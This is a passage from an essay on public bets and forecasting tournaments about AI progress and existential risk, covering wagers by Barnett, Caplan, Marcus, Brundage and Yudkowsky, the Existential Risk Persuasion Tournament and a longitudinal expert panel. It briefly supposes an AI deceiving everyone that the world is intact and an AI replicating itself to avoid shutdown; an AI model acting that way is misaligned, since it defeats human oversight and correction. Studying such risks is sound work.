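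In a later retrospective, Barnett criticized nearly everything else. The computing power used in large training runs had been doubling every six months, so he would lose on the billion-dollar milestone if that trend continued. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Most drivers cover well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla condition required something closer to ordinary competence than he had intended. He still thought the dishwasher robot was a sound choice.

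Barnett conceded in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed that December. When Barnett conceded, it was not clear that AI had reached any of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged well above 80% on MMLU, but the milestone required 80% on every subject. He thought he would lose eventually and did not want to spend years hearing people declare victory early. AI reached the Olympiad milestone in July 2025, before the first deadline, but no ruling on the list was needed because both had already conceded.

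Losing led Barnett to move his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. A reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim of danger within three to seven years. Barnett disagreed, because he sees a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and expects regulation or war to cause further delays.

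One of the people Barnett was betting against, who had made the original claim but had by then retracted it, thought AI could become dangerous through software engineering alone while still handling dishes and traffic badly. If so, failure on the robot and Tesla milestones would not have been evidence against that view. Another reader pointed out that somebody who gives a danger a 30% chance has no obvious reason to accept a bet that requires 50% or 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them much more. That may be true, but it is a further claim about how AI will develop, and the two sides disagreed about it too.

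### Exams, pictures and open letters

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on fast progress. ChatGPT had earned a D on a labour economics midterm from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise. He bet Barnett $500 that no AI would earn an A on five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett chooses the AI, Caplan grades it like a student, and another economist can throw out an exam if Barnett thinks it unfair.

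Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and a B in three years. He suspected at first that his blog post had ended up in the training data, so he tried a second exam, from a new course with no past exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reported that it got the top score. Caplan did not concede, since he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, but he said that base rates had failed him.

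A bettor whose forecast proves right can also claim victory too soon. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, bet that within three years an AI would draw pictures that correctly combined the details of five written descriptions. Three months later he announced that he had won. Readers objected, so the head of a data-labelling company asked his staff to judge the pictures, and they found against Alexander. He agreed to wait, and in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) he reported that the official judge had ruled for him.

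Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, has had trouble finding an opponent. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, challenged him to bet on it. As Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Marcus put up $100,000, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and others raised the pool to half a million. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass at least three of five tests:

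- follow a film and explain its characters and conflicts
- do the same for a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not reply. Two years later he guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (Marcus, 2024) records an offer to bet $1 million against this prediction, which the investor Damion Hankejh raised to $10 million. Musk ignored that offer too. A few weeks before the deadline, he was telling people AGI might arrive in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

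Musk's second refusal is weak evidence that he did not believe his own forecasts. Marcus (2024) remarked that he would not have taken that bet either if he were Musk, because the sceptics needed to find only one intellectual task that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk's silence on the 2022 offer is stronger evidence, because that offer was fairer and he could easily afford it. But a very rich man may simply not bother to answer a critic's challenge.

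### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus found an opponent in December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them.

Four of the tasks come almost unchanged from the 2022 offer: understanding films, understanding novels, writing long programs and converting proofs into checkable form. The others are:

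- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- writing Pulitzer-calibre books
- writing Oscar-calibre screenplays
- making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries

This bet drops the cooking task because the bettors did not want the outcome to depend on advances in robotics. Four of the ten tasks are at or near the limit of what any human can do. Brundage needs AI to complete eight, so even if it manages the other six, it must also do two of these four.

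The pair also anticipated the objection that nobody might build a system for a task with no commercial value. A panel of judges, whom both must approve, will ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The pair relaxed the proof-conversion task after a mathematician raised concerns. The AI must now succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or easy to trace back to them.

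If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has a better than 91% chance of winning, and according to the announcement he was very confident. The odds reveal little about Marcus, who would profit on average with a 10% chance of winning, and an added note warns readers not to infer his beliefs from them. Both men will donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the bet decides who picks the charities.

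Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance in January 2025. If he wins, the result will favour his view over theirs by at least 5 to 1, and if he loses, it will favour theirs by at least 9 to 1. We can learn far more from either result than from the Olympiad forecast, because Brundage was almost certain of an event that the forecasters doubted.

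### Bets on the economy

Some bets are about AI's effect on the economy rather than its abilities. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed such a bet on X, and he agreed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill within two days. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year at some point before the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. At these stakes, the bet is fair to someone who gives such growth a 20% chance.

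The terms address several ways to win on a technicality. Output must be 15% above its previous peak, measured at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. A later, more reliable estimate settles close results. But output per person would also rise if a disaster killed many people and left the automated factories running, so the optimists about growth could win even this bet because of a catastrophe.

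Freddie deBoer, a writer who doubts that AI will change much, offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy will still be basically normal in February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* explains that deBoer wanted to avoid vague terms like AGI, which people can redefine later. The terms quoted by zeshen (2026) define normal broadly, allowing unemployment of up to 18% and total output anywhere from 30% lower to 35% higher than in February 2026. An economy that grew by 10% a year for three years would meet the output condition but probably fail another, which caps productivity growth over the three years at 20%.

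DeBoer wins only if every condition holds, so a single failure would lose him the bet. One condition is that no occupational category loses half its jobs, but zeshen, who otherwise sided with him, thought some categories were small enough to lose half anyway.

Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, both expected AI to advance more gradually than the fastest forecasts imply, but they bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The bet defined a crash as a fall in revenue for at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. Remmelt put the probability of a crash at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%. A crash would therefore be stronger evidence for Remmelt's view (about 6 to 1) than no crash would be for Marcus's (1.3 to 1).

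| Bettors | Event | Stakes for and against | Fair if the chance is | Deadline | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven milestones | $500 v. $500 | 50% | 1 January 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | The same | $1,500 v. $500 | 75% | 1 January 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
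| Barnett v. Caplan | AI earns an A on five of six exams | $500 v. $500 | 50% | 30 January 2029 | Caplan declined to concede in 2023 |
| Marcus, Wadhwa and others, to Musk | AI passes three of five tests | $500,000 pool | – | 2029 | No reply from Musk |
| Marcus and Hankejh, to Musk | AI surpasses the smartest humans | $10 million | – | End of 2025 | No reply; deadline passed |
| Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 91% | End of 2027 | Pending |
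| Remmelt v. Marcus (of the forum) | AI market crashes | $5,000 v. $25,000 | 17% | End of 2026 | Pending |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho | 15% growth in output per person | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | End of 2033 | Pending |

### Fast or slow, safe or dangerous

Everything in the table except the market-crash bet is about whether AI will advance quickly, and none of it is about whether advanced AI will be dangerous. Brundage and Marcus disagree sharply about the next few years, yet both worry about rapid progress. Brundage thinks AI development needs brakes, and Marcus would like much better ways of aligning AI with human values before it goes further.

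Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided about whether the result will be wonderful or terrible, so he bet on both outcomes together. Caplan will pay him $5,000 if there is a dramatic change in either direction by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan wrote that he expected AI to be more like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

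Caplan's record is the clearest evidence that someone can revise their view of AI's capabilities without coming to believe it will cause human extinction. GPT-4's exam results changed his mind about what AI could do, as he candidly admitted, but in 2026 he was still scoffing at the idea of extinction and betting against it.

This is a consistent position. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a skeptic both give powerful AI a 70% chance of arriving this century. The concerned forecaster thinks that, if it arrives, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the skeptic thinks 1%, so their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 14% and 0.7%. People who expect fast progress then win several bets, and both forecasters raise their estimate for powerful AI to 90%. The concerned forecaster's probability of catastrophe rises to 18% and the skeptic's to 0.9%. Both are more worried, but the gap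 between them has grown from about 13 percentage points to about 17.

The bets would bring people together only if a skeptic's doubts rested mainly on slow progress, as some people's do.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects human extinction cannot gain from a normal bet on it, because she and her opponent will be dead if she is right, and she has to pay if she is wrong. She should therefore refuse at any odds, so no one can infer her beliefs from her refusal.

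Yudkowsky and Caplan avoided this problem in January 2017 by reversing the order of payment. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human goals has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the full terms, published in Caplan (2017), Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI to end the world. Neither side may argue that the world has secretly ended and that an AI is deceiving everyone about it.

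The bet is a loan that the borrower keeps if the world ends. To see what it implies about their beliefs, let p be the probability that the world ends before 2030, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation. Money grows by a factor of (1 + r)^13 in 13 years. The bet is fair when Yudkowsky's expected repayment equals what $100 would have grown to:

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)^13

At an interest rate of zero, this gives p = 50%. At 2% a year, $100 would have grown to about $129, so the break-even probability falls to about 35%. At 4% it is about 17%, and at 5.5% it reaches zero, because an ordinary investment would have doubled Caplan's money. Caplan therefore described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario.

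If 2% was the right rate for both men, then Yudkowsky gave the end of the world by 2030 at least a 35% chance, and Caplan gave it less. But the deal could have other explanations. For example, Yudkowsky may need money now more than a bank's interest rate would reflect, perhaps to spend on preventing the catastrophe. Even someone who thinks the world is safe would have reason to take Caplan's $100 if he were willing to borrow at more than 5.5% above inflation. Anyone able to borrow at 2% would do better to go to a bank, whatever he thinks about AI, because he would owe $129 rather than $200.

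Yudkowsky might also fail to pay. One of Caplan's readers thought this mattered more than interest rates or the chance of doom, because both men or their heirs have to remember a small debt for 13 years. If there is a 20% chance that Yudkowsky never pays even if the world survives, the break-even probability at 2% interest falls from 35% to about 19%. Another reader noted that the credit risk is linked to Yudkowsky's beliefs about AI, since a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

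Yudkowsky also warned people not to read much into the bet. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one of them against AlphaGo, which he later cited as a surprise to people who expect smooth progress. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said that accepting the bet did not necessarily mean he had a strong view about the odds, but that people might still infer something from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could ask for.

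*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second taker, Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. The shorter wait makes this bet a better measure of belief. If Caplan wins, he doubles his money in under four years, a return of at least 19% a year, so ordinary interest hardly affects the calculation. At 2% interest, the break-even probability of the world ending is about 46%, compared with 35% for the earlier bet. Few people with good credit would borrow at 19% unless they expected the world to end before they had to repay, though some would do it for the publicity.

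Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks a sincere one would. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom within a few years, but less so to someone who puts the chance at 20% this century. She will probably have to repay the loan, and the harm of going bankrupt may outweigh the benefit of the extra spending. Many concerned people also care more about preventing the catastrophe than about having fun before it, and a bank will not lend someone more because she thinks the world is ending.

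Prepayment means that each side can expect to profit given its own beliefs, but it does not make the outcome much more informative. If the world ends, nobody will be left to learn from the result. If the world is intact on 1 January 2030, the result will favour Caplan's view by about 1.5 to 1 over a view that gave a 35% chance of the world ending by then. Someone who began at even odds between the two views would move to about 61% for Caplan's. The result would not count against the view that catastrophe will come later in the century.

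Unlike the others, one bet tests whether powerful AI is dangerous, which is closer to what people disagree about. A reader using the name entirelyuseless described it under Caplan's 2017 post and said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world survives it. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky owes nothing, so slow progress cannot make him lose. The reader thought the main uncertainty was whether such an AI would ever exist. The bet cannot be settled until someone builds one, which is too late for the result to help people avoid the danger.

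### What interest rates might reveal

Caplan's remark about interest rates suggests looking for the same beliefs in financial markets. If many people thought the world might end soon, they would save less and borrow more, as Caplan says a doomer should. Lenders would want a higher return, so interest rates would rise. People who expected AI to make them rich would behave similarly, because they would have little reason to save for a future in which they will have plenty.

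Economists often describe the effect of expected wealth with a formula called the Ramsey rule. With an extra term for the risk of extinction, it is approximately:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (θ × expected growth in consumption)

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1, and people expect their consumption to grow by 1% a year. With no risk of extinction, the real rate is 2%. A 35% chance of extinction over 13 years is about 3.3% a year, which would raise the rate to about 5.3%, close to Caplan's 5.5%. With no risk of extinction but expected consumption growth of 10% a year, the rate would be 11%. So if long-term rates are low, investors as a group probably do not expect extinction or such rapid growth soon.

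This has a great advantage over private bets, because bond markets are enormous and investors who misjudge the future lose a lot of money. But a high interest rate would not show which outcome investors expected, since extinction and explosive growth would both raise it. Karnofsky's bet with Caplan has the same ambiguity.

The effect of AI on saving is also uncertain. A worker who expects AI to take his job may save more, even if the economy is about to boom. If the gains go mostly to people who already own shares, the average growth rate is a poor guide to what most savers expect for themselves. Interest rates also respond to government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations, so a change of one percentage point could have nothing to do with AI.

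Even a clear reading would show only what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Markets normally correct such mistakes because anyone who spots one can profit from it, but this is much harder when the mistake is about extinction. An investor who thinks everyone else is too calm can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if others become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If they stay calm until the end, she gets nothing for being right and the mistake goes uncorrected.

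## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show about short-term forecasts and long-term risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers would devastate humanity by 2100. They also forecast many smaller developments over the next few years, such as AI's scores on particular tests.

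The institute could therefore see whether people who disagreed about 2100 also disagreed about the next few years. Once those years had passed, it could check whether the people who had been right about them tended to share a view of the rest of the century.

### How the tournament worked

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts came from several fields, and only some specialized in AI. According to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, each person first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. After discussing the questions, they could revise their answers. The organizers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again. Finally,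 everyone could read what the other teams had said and update once more.

The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. It also rewarded participants for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a reason to share important information.

Neither reward works for a question about 2100, because nobody can judge the answer for decades. For some questions, the organizers therefore asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts and paid them for accuracy, a method *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls reciprocal scoring. If a forecaster thinks her peers are careful and have the same evidence, her best guess at their answer is the one she would reach by thinking hard about the question herself. Paying her for an accurate guess therefore rewards careful thinking before the outcome is known.

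But the method rewards participants for predicting the crowd even when they think the crowd is wrong. An expert who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20% would earn more by guessing that superforecasters will say less than 1%. So it matters that participants also gave their own forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the participants who were best at predicting others' views tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because people often assume that others think as they do. Most participants thought extinction unlikely, so those who shared that view had an advantage in predicting what others thought.

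### What the two groups expected

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They also disagreed about the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the corresponding totals for all causes in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

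| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |

The first two rows give the AI experts' forecasts, and the last two combine forecasts from experts in every field. Karger cautioned that nobody yet knows how best to get people to state very small probabilities, so all of these numbers may be too high or too low.

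For AI, the median forecast for extinction is about a quarter of the median for catastrophe among experts, and about 18% of it among superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is imprecise, because different people may be in the middle on each question. But the ratios suggest that the two groups roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause human extinction, and disagreed mostly about whether such a catastrophe would happen.

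The experts were also more pessimistic about dangers besides AI. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk from advanced biotechnology, and the experts' figure was about 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and about 140 times for extinction. Karger said people who thought one danger was large tended to think the others were too. So part of the dispute about AI may come from a broader disagreement about how fragile civilization is, which news about AI would do little to settle.

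Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion.

### Agreeing about the near future

According to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction. When forecasts nearly match, the outcome gives a likelihood ratio close to 1, so short-term events are unlikely to settle the disagreement about extinction.

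Suppose the concerned give an AI milestone a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and the skeptics give it 25%. If it happens, the evidence favours the concerned by only 1.2 to 1. An observer who started at even odds would need about 12 independent milestones like this, all favouring the concerned, to become 90% confident in their view.

Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. This group also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues think these results are consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and doing so more freely when they won't face embarrassment over a wrong forecast for a long time. Ideal reasoners should move closer together during months of discussion, since a well-informed person's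 disagreement is itself evidence.

This may be part of the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the concerned view were sincere and carefully reasoned. As Yudkowsky argued to Christiano, a person can be confident about how a process ends without making unusual forecasts about the next few years. Someone could also accuse the superforecasters of assuming that the world will carry on as usual, since they too face no embarrassing result before 2100. We cannot tell from the tournament which side, if either, was reasoning badly.

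### Who was right about the first three years?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checks the forecasts on questions that had resolved by the middle of that year, 38 out of 172 by the institute's count. These 38 questions concern AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

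Both groups underestimated AI. The table below uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the check, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
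| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts gave the Olympiad result about the same chance as Christiano had in his forecast with Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters gave it a much lower chance.

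Participants had been warned that forecasters could underestimate AI progress. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes a check of earlier benchmark forecasts, done by July 2022 while the tournament was still running, which found that real performance was far above what most forecasters had expected. But participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they missed the event that made many people take language models seriously.

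All four results in the table favour the experts over the superforecasters. If the results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. If any one result guaranteed the others, the combined ratio would be between 2 and 4 to 1.

The two groups disagreed somewhat about the near future, and their accuracy differed slightly. However, that difference was between two professions' expectations about the speed of AI. Some of the experts thought the risk from AI was low, and the people most worried about AI did not stand out on short-range questions. The results are therefore much weaker evidence for the concerned view than the ratios suggest.

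The experts' advantage also disappeared when the institute looked beyond AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

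In both fields, the experts thus expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The two fields had different experts, so the pattern may not reflect a shared tendency. But we should hesitate before treating the AI results as a sign of superior insight.

Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups beat educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely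 events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

### Does accuracy now tell us whom to trust about 2100?

The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped there might be a link. If the most accurate forecasters had all been calm about AI, or all worried, outsiders would have had a reason to lean towards their view.

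One can easily read too much into this. A score on a few dozen questions reflects luck as well as skill, and luck hides any relationship between skill and belief. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and belief in AI catastrophe is 0.3, and that skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. The correlation one would expect to see is then

0.3 × √0.30 ≈ 0.16

With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a modest relationship. If the true correlation were 0.7, the expected measured correlation would be about 0.38, and the institute would almost certainly have detected it. The null result is therefore evidence against a very strong relationship, but it is consistent with a modest one.

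The score may also be a poor measure of how well someone judges AI risk. Most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without knowing anything about whether people could control a very capable machine. The AI questions covered one short period in which language models improved quickly. A forecaster who happened to expect that would do well on several of them at once, so they amount to fewer independent tests than there are questions.

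More questions will resolve in 2030, including several on AI's place in the economy. One of the tournament's more useful questions for distinguishing between superforecasters and experts is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and an observer who began at even odds between the two groups would become 90% confident in the experts. If he does not, as is likely, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, and her confidence in the experts would fall only from 50% to 48%.

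### The panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute began a much longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants earn more for accurate forecasts, and before forecasting they see the rules for how each question will be resolved.

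In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected slightly more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar answers. But individuals within these groups disagreed a great deal, so knowing someone's profession helps little in predicting what they expect from AI. About half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

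Experts underestimated AI in the survey of November and December 2025, as they had in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the miss is smaller than it sounds.

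In the same survey, some participants gave similar forecasts for opposite reasons. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI companies to become very valuable and to build many data centres. Some participants explained these trends as a financial bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more staff. Data centres appearing on schedule would fit both explanations. A question about the companies' revenue afterwards would distinguish between them better.

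By the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters had caught up with the experts and in some cases overtaken them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts for artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human.

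In both groups, the median participant gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. For the end of 2026, the two groups' forecasts of task length were almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures these abilities, reported a model that could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours.

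The institute also repeated a question from 2025 about AI's importance by 2040, on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half in nine months. Progress in AI during that time may have brought the two groups' views closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 failed to do. The comparison is loose because the panel has different members and answered a different question.

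But the two groups moved together on how much AI will matter, which is a separate question from whether it will cause a catastrophe. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Even these answers don't show their views on catastrophe, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm for 20 years and still worry about what follows.

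Some of the panel's questions also have the weakness of reciprocal scoring, because their answers depend on what the panel will say. Someone who is sure that a machine is generally intelligent may still doubt that most experts will say so. A reader found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented one such question, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

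The panel's main advantage over the tournament is that its questions resolve continually. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether short-term accuracy is associated with any view of the long term. After three years of monthly surveys, they should have far more than 38 answers for that test.

### Did the participants try hard enough, and were they the right people?

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the best-known objections to the tournament in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He suspected that many participants had hardly come across the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, perhaps including some who counted as AI experts because they worked on something like robot arms. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb these arguments in a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to think about.

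Clancy says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which is a lot for a survey. But they had 59 questions, many of them for several dates, so even 60 hours left only about an hour for each question. Some later said that the discussion had been limited. One recalled that only about a third of his group took part, and a biology expert said that rules against sharing dangerous information had made it harder to persuade the superforecasters. These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, but they are consistent with how little time participants had for each question.

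Karger replied, in the interview with Rodriguez, that critics can make this complaint about any such project and should say how much engagement would be enough. He saw no evidence that people would agree after a thousand hours. That is fair, but nobody has tried it, so there is also no evidence that they wouldn't. The objection weakens the finding that participants failed to persuade each other much more than it weakens the tournament's other findings. If people barely discussed AI, that failure is unsurprising, and we can learn little about the arguments from it. A lack of discussion doesn't excuse the forecasts that both groups got wrong.

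The experts' 3% may be too low if they knew too little about AI risk. But people who study existential risk for a living may have chosen the subject because they already thought the danger was large, and a panel of them would then give estimates that are too high. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. That is impressive, but it is little evidence that they can predict an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

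The later panel answers part of this objection. Its organizers sought out the most cited AI researchers, technical staff at leading AI companies and prominent economists, and found the same broad agreement with superforecasters about the pace of progress. However, only 61 of the 719 computer scientists on their list took part. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, and their main conclusions did not change. This weighting corrects for differences they can observe, such as a person's field, but would miss a difference in how worried people are if it were unrelated to those characteristics.

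Neither exercise grouped people by their views on the danger from AI. The tournament compared superforecasters with experts, and each group included people who were worried and people who were not. The institute's 2023 follow-up study recruited people because they disagreed strongly about AI, and had them discuss only that subject.

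## How can one measure whether an observation would separate two views?

The tournament's organizers chose its questions themselves, but for their 2023 follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned experts and skeptics to look for questions. The researchers wanted questions about events before 2030 that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so they needed a way to tell good candidates from poor ones.

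The study's two measures use participants' estimates of how likely an event is and what their forecast of catastrophe would become if that event happened. Each participant could give these estimates, but few could name one event that would make them abandon their view, as a double crux requires.

Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the larger question U (here, whether AI causes the catastrophe) from the answer to a candidate crux C. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement about U should shrink, on average, once both know the answer to C.

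### What one person expects to learn

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her 20% to 28%. This also fixes what she should think if it doesn't, because her two possible later forecasts must average out to the one she holds now:

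0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × P(U if not C)

So she would fall to 15.7%.

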